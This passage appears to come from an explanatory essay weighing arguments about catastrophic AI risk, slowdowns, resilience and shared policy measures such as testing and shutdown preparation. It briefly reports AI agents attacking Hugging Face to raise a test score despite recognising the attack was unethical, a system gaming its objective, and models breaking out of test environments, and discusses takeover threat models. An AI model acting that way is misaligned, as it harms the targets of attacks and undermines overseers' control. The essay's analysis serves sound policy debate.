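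For the argument for an existential catastrophe to work, many AI systems must want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. It is not enough that power is useful. Thorstad finds no good argument that AI systems would want power this much. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned in a strict sense, but nobody would need to fear it. Known examples of badly trained systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve simple software that did not understand what its designers wanted. He also thinks that mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treat power as the ability to keep options open, do not show that an AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

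Language models, by contrast, encode a lot of knowledge about human morality. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's knowledge of what people value is weak evidence about how it would act. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. But those agents were trying to get a better test score and showed no sign of seeking to rule anyone, as Thorstad would expect.

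Thorstad's criticism shows a gap in the leading arguments, but it does not show that the danger is small. It is a reason to lower one's estimate of one route to disaster, and a good reason to reject claims that doom is nearly certain. It does not affect the risk that a person misuses AI to make a weapon, or that many connected systems fail together. Someone whose main worry is an engineered pandemic could accept everything Thorstad argues and still want stricter controls on AI's biological abilities.

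### Resilience and "normal technology"

Other critics think a slowdown addresses the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that better AI methods affect the world only after companies turn them into products and people change how they work, which takes decades. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

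Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that make hospitals and regulators careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think most harm comes from how people use AI, so they see little reason to restrict its development. They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, whose likely harms include inequality.

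Events since then have partly supported them. AI can now prove famous theorems, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by AI agents. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describes a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended work. The three writers now expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

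Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures. They argue that highly capable models will remain widely available, so nobody can rely on alignment or restricted access alone. Stronger public health systems, more secure software and manual backups help no matter who builds the dangerous AI, and they don't require rivals to agree to anything. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, resilience can lower both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that people never recover from one.

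Slow adoption is less reassuring than the comparison with electricity suggests. Danger does not always make an organisation cautious. The American military used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a single day. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can use a new model the day it comes out, long before many of their victims have stronger defences.

If institutions change slowly while AI improves quickly, defences will fall further behind, and slower AI development would help them catch up. Axios quotes Altman as saying after the Hugging Face attack that society might need time to "harden" around new capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they oppose protecting existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

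Resilience helps only against failures that leave people in control, such as an epidemic or a blackout. If a superintelligence could defeat every defence, stronger water systems would not save anyone. The case for resilience is therefore stronger for someone who mainly fears the damage weaker AI systems could do than for someone who mainly fears a takeover by much stronger ones.

### Measures that both sides can accept

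Some measures, most clearly independent testing and incident reports, are worthwhile under almost any view of the risk. Amodei wants a law requiring evaluators inside companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal. Better information also helps people who think the risk is low, because it could prove them right and remove the case for delay.

Better security for model weights should be just as acceptable. People who fear misuse want to keep dangerous models from criminals, and people who fear China want to stop its spies from stealing them. A careful company can also wait longer if its lead is secure. People who favour openly published models would object only if governments used security as a reason to ban publication altogether.

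Both sides can also support stronger defences for essential services. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Spending on backups and trained staff would be worthwhile even if the next disaster were a storm or an ordinary software fault.

Preparing to slow down requires far less sacrifice than slowing down. Ways to verify large training runs, contacts between governments and rehearsed shutdown procedures would be useful both to someone who wants a halt next year and to Bostrom, who favours a short pause when researchers can learn most. Opponents may worry that a government with such tools will use them too readily, so the law could require a specific test result before anyone used them and set an end date for any pause unless new evidence justified extending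 it.

The parties will find it harder to agree on which test result should trigger a delay. A rule might delay any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that repeatedly broke out of its test environment. People who think the risk is low would want strong evidence of danger before delaying a model, while people who think it is high would want strong evidence of safety before launching one. The parties could still agree on the tests and the consequences of failing them before any company knows whether its own model will fail.

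Supporters of a complete halt will find all of this inadequate, and some fear that modest rules make a reckless project look respectable. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. That follows for someone who expects disaster with 90 per cent probability, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and weighs that against the 62 million people who die each year.
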